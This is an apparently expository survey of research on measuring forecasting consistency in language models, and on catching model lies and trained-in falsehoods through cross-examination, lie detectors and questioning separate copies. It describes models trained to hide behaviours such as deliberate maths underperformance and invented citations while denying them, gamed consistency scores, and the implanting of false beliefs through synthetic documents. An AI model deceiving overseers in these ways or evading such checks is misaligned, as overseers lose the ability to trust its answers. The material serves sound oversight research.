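| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The two narrow ranges do not overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to the wide range's 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 26.11 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays exactly what the bettor owes on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way, and the three trades add up to one ticket, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011 per unit staked.

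Without the limit on the stake, the bettor could repeat the bets and win any amount. The limit also makes the profit a measure of how far the forecasts are from coherent ones. Raising both narrow forecasts by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the wide one by 1.1 makes them add up. Moving every forecast by less than that would not, so at least one of the three must be 1.1 points or more from the true probability.

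### Ten checks on one scale

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* uses betting to score forecasts of world events. Paleka and Tramèr, two of the three researchers behind the 2023 experiment, wrote it with five others. The table lists the paper's ten checks, where P(A) is the probability of A. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check on questions from forecasting websites.

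| Check | What must hold | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if B must be true whenever A is | 27% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) | 48% |
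| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B) | 47% |

The consequence check uses probabilities to state the strict form of the argument from implied consequences. A claim cannot be more probable than something that must be true if the claim is true. In the invented hospital example, the model fails this check by 50 percentage points, because it gave the claim a probability of 70% but gave the national total implied by the claim only 20%.

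The expected evidence check serves a similar purpose for causal consequences. With the probabilities from the factory example, the chance of a rise in unemployment claims must be (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 55%.

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's winnings by making the price move as the bettor trades, instead of capping the stake. If *p* is the forecast that an event will happen and *q* the forecast that it will not, the guaranteed profit is:

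profit = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the calculation runs as follows:

1. √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.447
2. √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.548
3. −2 × ln(0.447 + 0.548) = 0.01

The researchers count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 miss 100% by one point and give a profit of only 0.0001, about one-hundredth of the profit from a ten-point gap near 50%, so small random differences between answers hardly affect the score. The formula is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057, because a 1% chance means odds of 99 to 1 against, while an 89% chance means odds of only about 8 to 1 in favor.

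### Does the score predict accuracy?

An overseer could use such a score to compare forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes, if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this link on past events with eight language models, running most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and wrote 1,000 more from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows how closely the arbitrage profit on each check correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

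| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| **All ten combined** | **0.62** | **0.49** |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, but most of the others, including the consequence check, did not. However, the study had at most 15 forecasters, and with so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. About half of the correlations in the table are weaker than that, including the −0.36 for negation, so it does not show that forecasters who contradict themselves are more accurate. The uncertainty is larger still because many of the forecasters were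 the same model with a different prompt.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score. They asked 14 questions about each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models that differed about a hundredfold in consistency had nearly the same accuracy.

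This makes consistency easier to measure than accuracy. The data clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models by consistency, but only 32 by accuracy. It also means that a large difference in consistency may correspond to a difference in accuracy too small to matter. All the questions concerned share prices, so the correlation may be weaker for questions about elections or wars.

General ability could explain the correlation, since a more capable model may be better at both forecasting and probability. Paleka and colleagues checked how well the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, predicted their Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks.

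The logic of Cornfield's condition applies here too. If a common cause fully explains a correlation between two things, it must correlate with each of them at least that strongly. Exam results therefore cannot fully account for the 0.92 correlation between the conditional check and accuracy, because they correlate with accuracy at only 0.55. But an exam is an imperfect measure of ability, and a better measure might account for more of the correlation.

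Memorization is another possible common cause in the share-price study. Several of the models had training data from after the dates in question, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and perfectly consistent.

### What else changes the score

A confident model can look consistent because answers near 0 or 100% leave little room for a small contradiction. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) controlled for this when comparing Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. On 480 pairs of opposite statements, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 6 percentage points. Qwen's differed by 29 points when its answers were read from the model's probabilities for its first word, and by 12 points when the model wrote them out. The gap between Jev and Qwen's first-word probabilities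 remained among pairs where both systems gave the statement a similar probability, so confidence did not explain it.

Even for a single model, the score depends heavily on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question in a separate session and added a short note that should not have affected the forecast. One note said that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less consistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The two notes with the largest effects were one saying that the user felt optimistic and one saying that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

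The gut feeling probably hurt consistency so much because it was included with every question. If the user's 70% raises the forecast for a gain from 60% to 65%, and in another session raises the forecast for "no gain" from 40% to 50%, the two forecasts now add up to 115%.

Useful information could also make the forecasts less consistent. Naming the company, adding a news headline about it and explaining a forecasting procedure each raised the arbitrage profit, but a summary of past returns lowered it. Repeating the questions would again have revealed little, because 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five runs.

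When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared, so the model can make its answers agree when it gets the questions together. An overseer looking for contradictions should therefore ask the questions separately, as different users would.

The score can be calculated before the outcomes are known, so the researchers could also ask about returns two, five and ten years ahead. The model's average arbitrage profit on these questions was 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

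### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making their answers consistent might improve their accuracy. A mathematical result partly supports this idea. Moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers their average squared error, whatever the outcome.

Suppose a model gives an event an 80% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening. The nearest coherent forecasts are 70% and 30%.

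| Outcome | Forecast | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | Will happen | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| | Will not happen | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| | **Total** | **0.20** | **0.18** |
| It does not happen | Will happen | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| | Will not happen | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| | **Total** | **1.00** | **0.98** |

The total improves by 0.02 in both cases, but one of the two forecasts always gets worse. If someone only wanted to know whether the event would happen and started with a good forecast of 80%, the correction would make that forecast worse if the event did happen.

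The same result means part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy is built in. Mistral Small 3.2's arbitrage profit of 0.199 implies that making its forecasts coherent would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst of the 15 models.

Paleka and colleagues tried the correction on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the system wrote a related question and had the model answer both. It then found the consistent forecasts that a bettor would move the prices to, and kept the corrected answer to the original question. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds. Inconsistency is the average arbitrage profit, and lower is better in every column.

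| Rule used for the correction | Inconsistency on that rule, before and after | Inconsistency on all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 (negation); 0.013, 0.001 (paraphrase) | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

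Every correction made the forecasts more consistent on the rule it targeted, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. Correcting with the negation rule made the forecasts less accurate and raised inconsistency on the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131. Correcting with paraphrases made them somewhat more accurate, perhaps because averaging two answers to the same question cancels some random error. Inconsistency across all ten rules tracked accuracy better than inconsistency on the targeted rule did. It fell in the two experiments where the Brier score improved and rose in the other two, though in one of them by only 0.001.

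The researchers tested few combinations because the cost grows so quickly. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question and costs about 2 cents with GPT-4o mini. Four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) moved a small Qwen model's answers to the nearest coherent ones without further training. This correction raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on pairs of opposite statements, but lowered it from 50% to 47% when it made two wordings of the same statement agree.

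The correction would be more useful if it identified which of two conflicting forecasts to trust. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a language model to do this by reading the reasoning behind each forecast. For a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched for information, the model improved the Brier score on ForecastBench by 9.3% and reduced measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90%. None of the alternatives they tried matched it on both accuracy and consistency. They warn that moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate.

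In the 80% and 40% example, such a model might detect that the 40% came from misreading the word "not", leave the 80% alone, and change the 40% to 20%. The contradiction would only show that something needed attention, and most of the benefit would come from judging the reasoning.

### Training for accuracy

Researchers can also train a model for accuracy and test whether it becomes more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on open-ended questions about later events.

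The researchers then ran the ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. Nine of the ten average arbitrage profits fell:

| Check | Change after training |
|---|---|
| And | −75% |
| Consequence | −67% |
| Paraphrase | −33% |
| But | −31% |
| And-or | −25% |
| Expected evidence | −18% |
| Conditional | −15% |
| Or | −12% |
| Double conditional | −3% |
| Negation | +46% |

Overall, the profit fell by 15%. The paper's main text gives an improvement of 44%, but its detailed results do not support that figure.

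This pattern casts some doubt on the correlations between consistency and accuracy across forecasters. When Paleka and colleagues compared different models, scores on the two conditional checks predicted accuracy best. Yet when one model became a better forecaster, its scores on those checks barely improved, and its negation score got much worse. An overseer using any of these checks to track the model's progress would have seen little improvement or a decline.

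### Training against a bettor

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposed using arbitrage profit as a penalty in training, and Dragonevskiy tried a version of this. Andrews argues that ordinary training on text makes some inconsistency inevitable. Suppose half the texts on a subject come from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly will follow the style of the question. It might give the claim a 70% chance in one style and 30% in the other, and a bettor could buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents and sell it at 70. More data or a larger model would not remove this gap, because both answers are correct predictions of the text.

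Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on simple facts, such as which city is a country's capital. He added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make when the model gave inconsistent probabilities to opposite statements, or to the same statement in Russian and English. The penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between the model's answers to opposite statements, but in two of four runs the model did no better than chance on questions that required combining facts. In these failures, the model either gave every statement a probability of 50% or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

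He then added a calibration term, which penalises the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth for statements whose truth is known. The table shows the results. Those for the models trained on facts alone and with both penalties are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Profit from opposite statements | Profit from two question formats | Facts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
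| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 | – |
| Facts, calibration term and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The arbitrage penalty clearly made the model more consistent, including on statements it had not seen in training. Whether it also improved accuracy is unclear, because the difference of two percentage points is within the normal variation between runs. The calibration term was needed to keep the model's answers tied to the truth, but it requires statements with known answers, which an overseer lacks on the hardest questions.

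Two of the ten runs still missed the stability target, one of them narrowly. When Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs fell to 51% on the facts. Weakening the arbitrage penalty or strengthening the calibration term prevented this in four further runs. All the experiments used short statements built from templates, so they do not show how the penalty would affect forecasts of world events.

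### Gaming the score

The collapsed runs show how a model can earn a good consistency score without learning anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the other three:

- **But:** P(A or B) should be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the answer is 0.5.
- **Conditional:** P(A and B) should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **Double conditional:** P(A and B and C) should be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

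These three also had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. That may be a coincidence in such a small study, but it makes sense that a check is more informative if a forecaster cannot pass it by being vague.

Scores can also account for how easy a rule is to satisfy. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules about which words a model should consider acceptable in a sentence. If a rule requires at least one of two statements to be true, answering 50% for each satisfies it with a probability of 75%. The score counts only the improvement over that baseline, so a model that always answers 50% gets zero, and one that satisfies the rule with a probability of 80% gets (0.80 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.2.

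No adjustment of this kind catches a forecaster that is certain and wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe someone sure that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This person can answer any set of related questions without contradiction and will never lose to a bettor who relies on logic alone. Dragonevskiy found a milder version in an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It looked almost perfectly consistent on his main measure, but it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 100%, including statements about invented people and objects.

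To make the checks harder to game during training, Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the ones it predicts the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tested a simple adversary, a small network that learned which bets to place from a pool in which half could never guarantee a profit. With training, the share of its stake on bets that could guarantee one rose from about 50% to 75%. Such an adversary makes contradictions harder to hide, but it can't exploit forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other.

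## Whether lies and trained-in falsehoods survive questioning

A forecaster that is certain and wrong can easily stay consistent. Staying consistent is harder for someone who lies about a particular event, because the lie has to fit everything else the listener knows or can ask about. Fluri and colleagues therefore hoped that consistency checks could help expose dishonest models.

### Why a lie should be hard to keep up

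In the essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the reasoning behind this hope. It comes down to four premises:

1. Facts are connected, so each one leaves traces in others.
2. A false statement therefore conflicts with something true.
3. When a question touches on that conflict, the liar needs another lie, which conflicts with more facts.
4. Nobody can foresee every question, so enough of them will expose a contradiction.

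In Yudkowsky's example, a man explains an absence by saying he was on a business trip to negotiate with a major client. The listener is impressed and offers to ring his boss to thank him. The man then has to add that the boss is out of the office, and one call would expose him.

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the fourth, because a conflict may exist where nobody can find it. Yudkowsky accepts this. For example, a penny on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. The sequel, *Dark Side Epistemology*, describes someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist it came from a beach. Yudkowsky expected the geologist to notice the lie, but a geologist among his readers replied that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches.

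The sequel also argues that a lie can spread from particular facts to general rules. People who deny evolution, for example, may end up rejecting ordinary standards of evidence. Large falsehoods are therefore hard to defend, but a careful liar can choose a small one. A man who needs an alibi for Tuesday can describe a lunch he really had on Monday. He can truthfully answer questions about the food, the waiter and the table, and only a question about the day, such as what the Tuesday special was, could catch him.

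One reader of the original essay applied this objection to AI. If an AI had acquired a goal that involved destroying humanity and denied it, the lie might not conflict with anything people could observe until the AI acted on the goal.

A more capable liar can also keep more of the story consistent. Asking 100 independent questions gives an 87% chance of catching a liar who slips up on one question in 50, but only a 2% chance of catching one who slips up on one in 5,000.

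### Unexpected questions in human interviews

Psychologists have tested the fourth premise on people. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some pairs had and others were pretending, and all had time to prepare. The interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately, then compared their answers. The liars' answers matched as well as the truth-tellers' on expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but less well when the interviewer asked where the nearest diners sat or requested a sketch of the room.

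The table gives accuracy figures from this experiment and related research, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Who or what judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie detection, 206 studies | People | 54% |
| Lunch interviews, expected questions | Overlap between the pair's answers | About chance |
| Lunch interviews, unexpected questions | Overlap between the pair's answers | Up to 80% |
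| Techniques that make lying mentally harder, many studies | People | 62% |
| The same techniques | Statistical analysis of the answers | 78% |
| Questions that hold back evidence | Trained interviewers | 85% |
| The interviewer's usual style, same experiment | Untrained interviewers | 56% |

In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students carried out an errand across a campus and another 60 pretended that they had. Ten trained interviewers then judged who was lying, and did no better than chance even when they asked unexpected questions. People who read the transcripts afterwards did better when the questions were unexpected. The answers may therefore contain clues that interviewers miss while conducting the conversation, which would not be a problem for a program that compares transcripts.

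Even a method that is 78% accurate gives only moderate evidence that someone is lying. If it is equally accurate on liars and truth-tellers, a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of 78 to 22, or about 3.5. If one person in ten is lying, that verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 28%.

A later review by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, describes an experiment that used an implied consequence. "Agents" had collected a decoder from another person, and the liars among them said they had collected it somewhere else. If their story was true, someone must have been there to hand it over. When the researchers asked for a sketch of the scene, 12 of 15 truth-tellers drew that person, but only 2 of 16 liars did.

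The highest figure in the table comes from comparing answers with an outside fact, though the experiments differ too much for a strict ranking. For example, an interviewer who has camera footage of the suspect's car on Sunday afternoon first asks whether anyone drove it that day. A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the footage often says no. This method doesn't depend on the liar making a mistake in the story, because even a consistent denial contradicts the footage.

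### Cross-examination by a second model

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, adapted this kind of questioning to language models. An examiner model receives another model's claim, asks that model a set of questions, follows up on the replies, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles with different prompts. Examinations averaged six or seven questions.

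When asked whether it was sure of its claims, GPT-3 withdrew only 18 to 23% of the false ones, depending on the set of questions. A majority vote of three cross-examinations, with GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, caught 71 to 78% of the false claims. About four in five of the claims rejected this way were false.

In a sample of examinations, the examiner tested implied consequences in 87.5% of those in which ChatGPT correctly rejected a claim. The examiner also rejected most falsehoods that the researchers had told the examined model to invent. With ChatGPT in both roles, it rejected 87 to 99% of them, which is better than GPT-3's result on honest mistakes. This doesn't show that cross-examination catches a model determined to lie, because the instructions during questioning asked the model to answer questions about its claim but didn't tell it to defend the falsehood.

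In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model's other answers were wrong too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a set of false facts that agreed with each other. For example, one model claimed that an octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces, has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron actually has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the model's answers were consistent because they describe a cube.

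A better-chosen consequence would have exposed the error:

1. Eight corners with three edges each make 24 edge ends, and so 12 edges.
2. Euler's formula for solids like these states that corners − edges + faces = 2.
3. The number of faces must therefore be 2 − 8 + 12 = 6, but an octahedron has eight by definition.

The model's own answers were therefore enough to refute the claim, provided that the examiner combined them with a fact from outside the conversation.

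### Lie detectors that ask about something else

Some researchers look for signs of lying without checking the story. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right one under an ordinary prompt. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions, none of them about the lie. Some concerned lying in general, some were simple facts, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They used the replies to estimate whether the model had lied, with a simple statistical classifier trained on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell.

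Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless because GPT-3.5 never answered yes. The classifier did much better, and it worked on several models it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was close to 1 on new topics. In role-plays that gave a model a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed, the AUROC fell to 0.76. When the user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

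In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later tested this detector and others on 13 models they had built from two versions of Qwen, each with a hidden behaviour learned in training. Some assumed that the user was female or male, others did badly at maths on purpose or invented citations, and all denied it when asked. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly.

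| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Internal activity after the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from the threshold for calling a reply a lie, which the researchers set so that only 1% of ordinary replies would exceed it. The AUROC figures show that the trained lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but too few exceeded the threshold.

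A separate model that read the liar's written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the hidden behaviour was visible in that reasoning.

Follow-up questions also help some detectors and hurt others. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the effect of adding an exchange in which the model confirms that it answered truthfully. This improved a detector on two of three data sets with Llama models but made it somewhat worse with Qwen models.

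Cooney and colleagues also needed evidence that their models had acquired the hidden assumption and were not just reciting a denial, so they looked for the assumption's consequences. In one test, a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", in which the form of the French verb depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A model trained to assume a female user wrote *je suis allée*, the feminine form. But when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

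An overseer could notice this contradiction by comparing two ordinary answers. One feminine verb would prove little, since the model had to choose some form, but the same choice across many unrelated requests would be hard to explain otherwise. On questions like this, the newer Qwen models acted on the trained assumption about gender 78% of the time, in either their answers or their reasoning. Unlike an overseer, the researchers had the advantage of knowing the secret when they wrote the questions.

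### Falsehoods that training has made consistent

All of these methods assume that the model still gives the truth in some of its answers. A model that has learned a falsehood as fact may not give the truth in any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their detector rarely flagged a lie when they replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, so it is unlikely to detect sincere errors.

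Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how well such falsehoods hold up. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and graded them by plausibility:

| Grade | Example of an implanted fact |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| An event before it ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
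| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

They compared three ways of implanting each fact. The first put a persuasive description of the fact in the model's prompt. The second directly altered the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact about it. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all set in a world where the fact was true.

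The tests went well beyond asking the model to repeat the fact. For the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, they included:

- **Practical tasks:** writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications:** describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, with no mention of the claim.
- **Fermi estimates:** estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.
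- **Self-critique:** finding the errors in a text that repeats the claim, or answering after a warning that recent training had included something false.
- **Debate:** defending the claim for four turns while another model points out contradictions.

Another model judged whether each reply fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

| Method | Distant consequences | Under challenge |
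|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually fitted the falsehood | The model often gave it up |
| Direct alteration | Mostly did not fit it | The falsehood did not hold up |
| Varied documents | Usually fitted the falsehood | The model usually kept it, except for some egregious errors |

The prompted model behaved most like a liar. It could work out what would follow from the falsehood, but it returned to the truth under pressure. After document training, the model often defended the falsehood in debate and cited supporting details from the invented documents.

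Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing only how many different prompts they used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of one description, the model repeated the falsehood in reply to direct questions nearly as reliably as it did after training on varied documents, but its answers about distant consequences fitted the falsehood much less often. A textbook on oven maintenance, a recipe and a safety manual each connect the false temperature to something else, so the model learns the falsehood together with many of its consequences. In terms of Yudkowsky's argument, the training also changes the surrounding facts, so fewer of them contradict the falsehood.

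The egregious errors were more fragile because they conflicted with too much that the model had already learned. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the year of a planet in a circular orbit would grow with the square of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth, so its year would last 27 of ours. The real figure is about 12, and it appears in many texts that the invented documents did not replace. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it.

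Longer reasoning hardly helped. When a Qwen model was told to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the falsehoods at least as firmly as smaller ones. Even labeling every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened only the egregious falsehoods.

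These results are discouraging for an overseer who compares a model's answers only with each other. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a 25% chance of being a shallow falsehood, which the model's other answers contradict, and a 25% chance of being a deep falsehood, which they support. The overseer asks ten questions about the claim's consequences. Each answer conflicts with the claim 30% of the time if the claim is a shallow falsehood, and 3% of the time if it is true or a deep falsehood. The table shows how the probabilities change if none of the ten answers conflicts with the claim.

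| The claim is | Before the questions | After ten consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 66% |
| A shallow falsehood | 25% | 1% |
| A deep falsehood | 25% | 33% |

The questions almost rule out the shallow falsehood, but they make the deep one more likely. Further questions of the same kind could never raise the probability that the claim is true above 67%. To be more confident than that, the overseer would need evidence from outside the model, such as a cookbook or a test in an oven.

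Access to the model's internal activity might also help. In one experiment, researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier identified most of the false ones, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Questioning is also least likely to expose the ones it missed.

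### Questioning separate copies

An overseer can put each question to a separate copy of the model, just as a factored verification chain gives each question its own prompt. No copy can see the other answers and adjust its own to match. The copies are then like the lunch companions in separate rooms. As Vrij (2010) points out, two liars have to avoid contradicting each other as well as the facts.

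Suppose an interviewer asks two people five questions with two possible answers each, such as who finished eating first. If truth-tellers agree on each question 90% of the time, they agree on all five 59% of the time. Liars who have to guess agree on each question half the time, and on all five 3% of the time. Full agreement therefore favours the story by a likelihood ratio of about 19.

Questioning copies of a model separately is a weaker test than questioning two people, because the copies can invent the same detail without communicating. If each copy answers "my friend finished first" 90% of the time, two copies agree on that question 82% of the time, and on all of five such questions 37% of the time. The likelihood ratio for agreement as evidence of truth then falls from 19 to 1.6. Questions with many possible answers help only if the model does not strongly favour one of them. An overseer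 can also vary the wording and context to make the copies less likely to invent the same detail.

As with voting, adding more copies of a model doesn't help if they all learned the same falsehood, such as the 450°F baking temperature. A different model may not share the error, but it is less useful for questions about what the first model did or why, unless it has independent records.

### Arguments too long to check

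Debate is meant for questions that a judge could not settle alone. Two models argue opposite sides, and the judge does not need to check a whole argument because the opposing model can point to the step that is wrong. This fails if neither model can find that step, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a debater claims that none of 1,048,576 sealed boxes contains a coin, and the judge has time to open only one. The debater splits this into two claims, that the left half of the boxes has no coin and that the right half has none. The opponent chooses a half to dispute, the debater divides that half again, and after 20 rounds one box remains for the judge to open. If one of the boxes does contain a coin, an opponent who knows which one will win every time, but an opponent who only has good evidence that the coin exists has to guess in each round, and has about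 one chance in a million of leading the judge to it.

The debater may not know where the coin is either. In that case, cross-examination cannot reveal where it is, and separate copies of the debater would have no hidden answer to contradict each other about.

A long technical argument can hide a flaw. An opponent can say that one of its hundred steps must be wrong, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. If a judge is 99% sure of each step and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is only 37%. But a judge who rejected every such argument would also reject the sound ones.

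Checking a consequence of the conclusion can sometimes avoid this problem, because nobody has to find the flaw. If the conclusion of a 300-step calculation is that a full reservoir would supply a city for a year, but the city emptied it in four months last summer at its usual rate of use, the conclusion is wrong.
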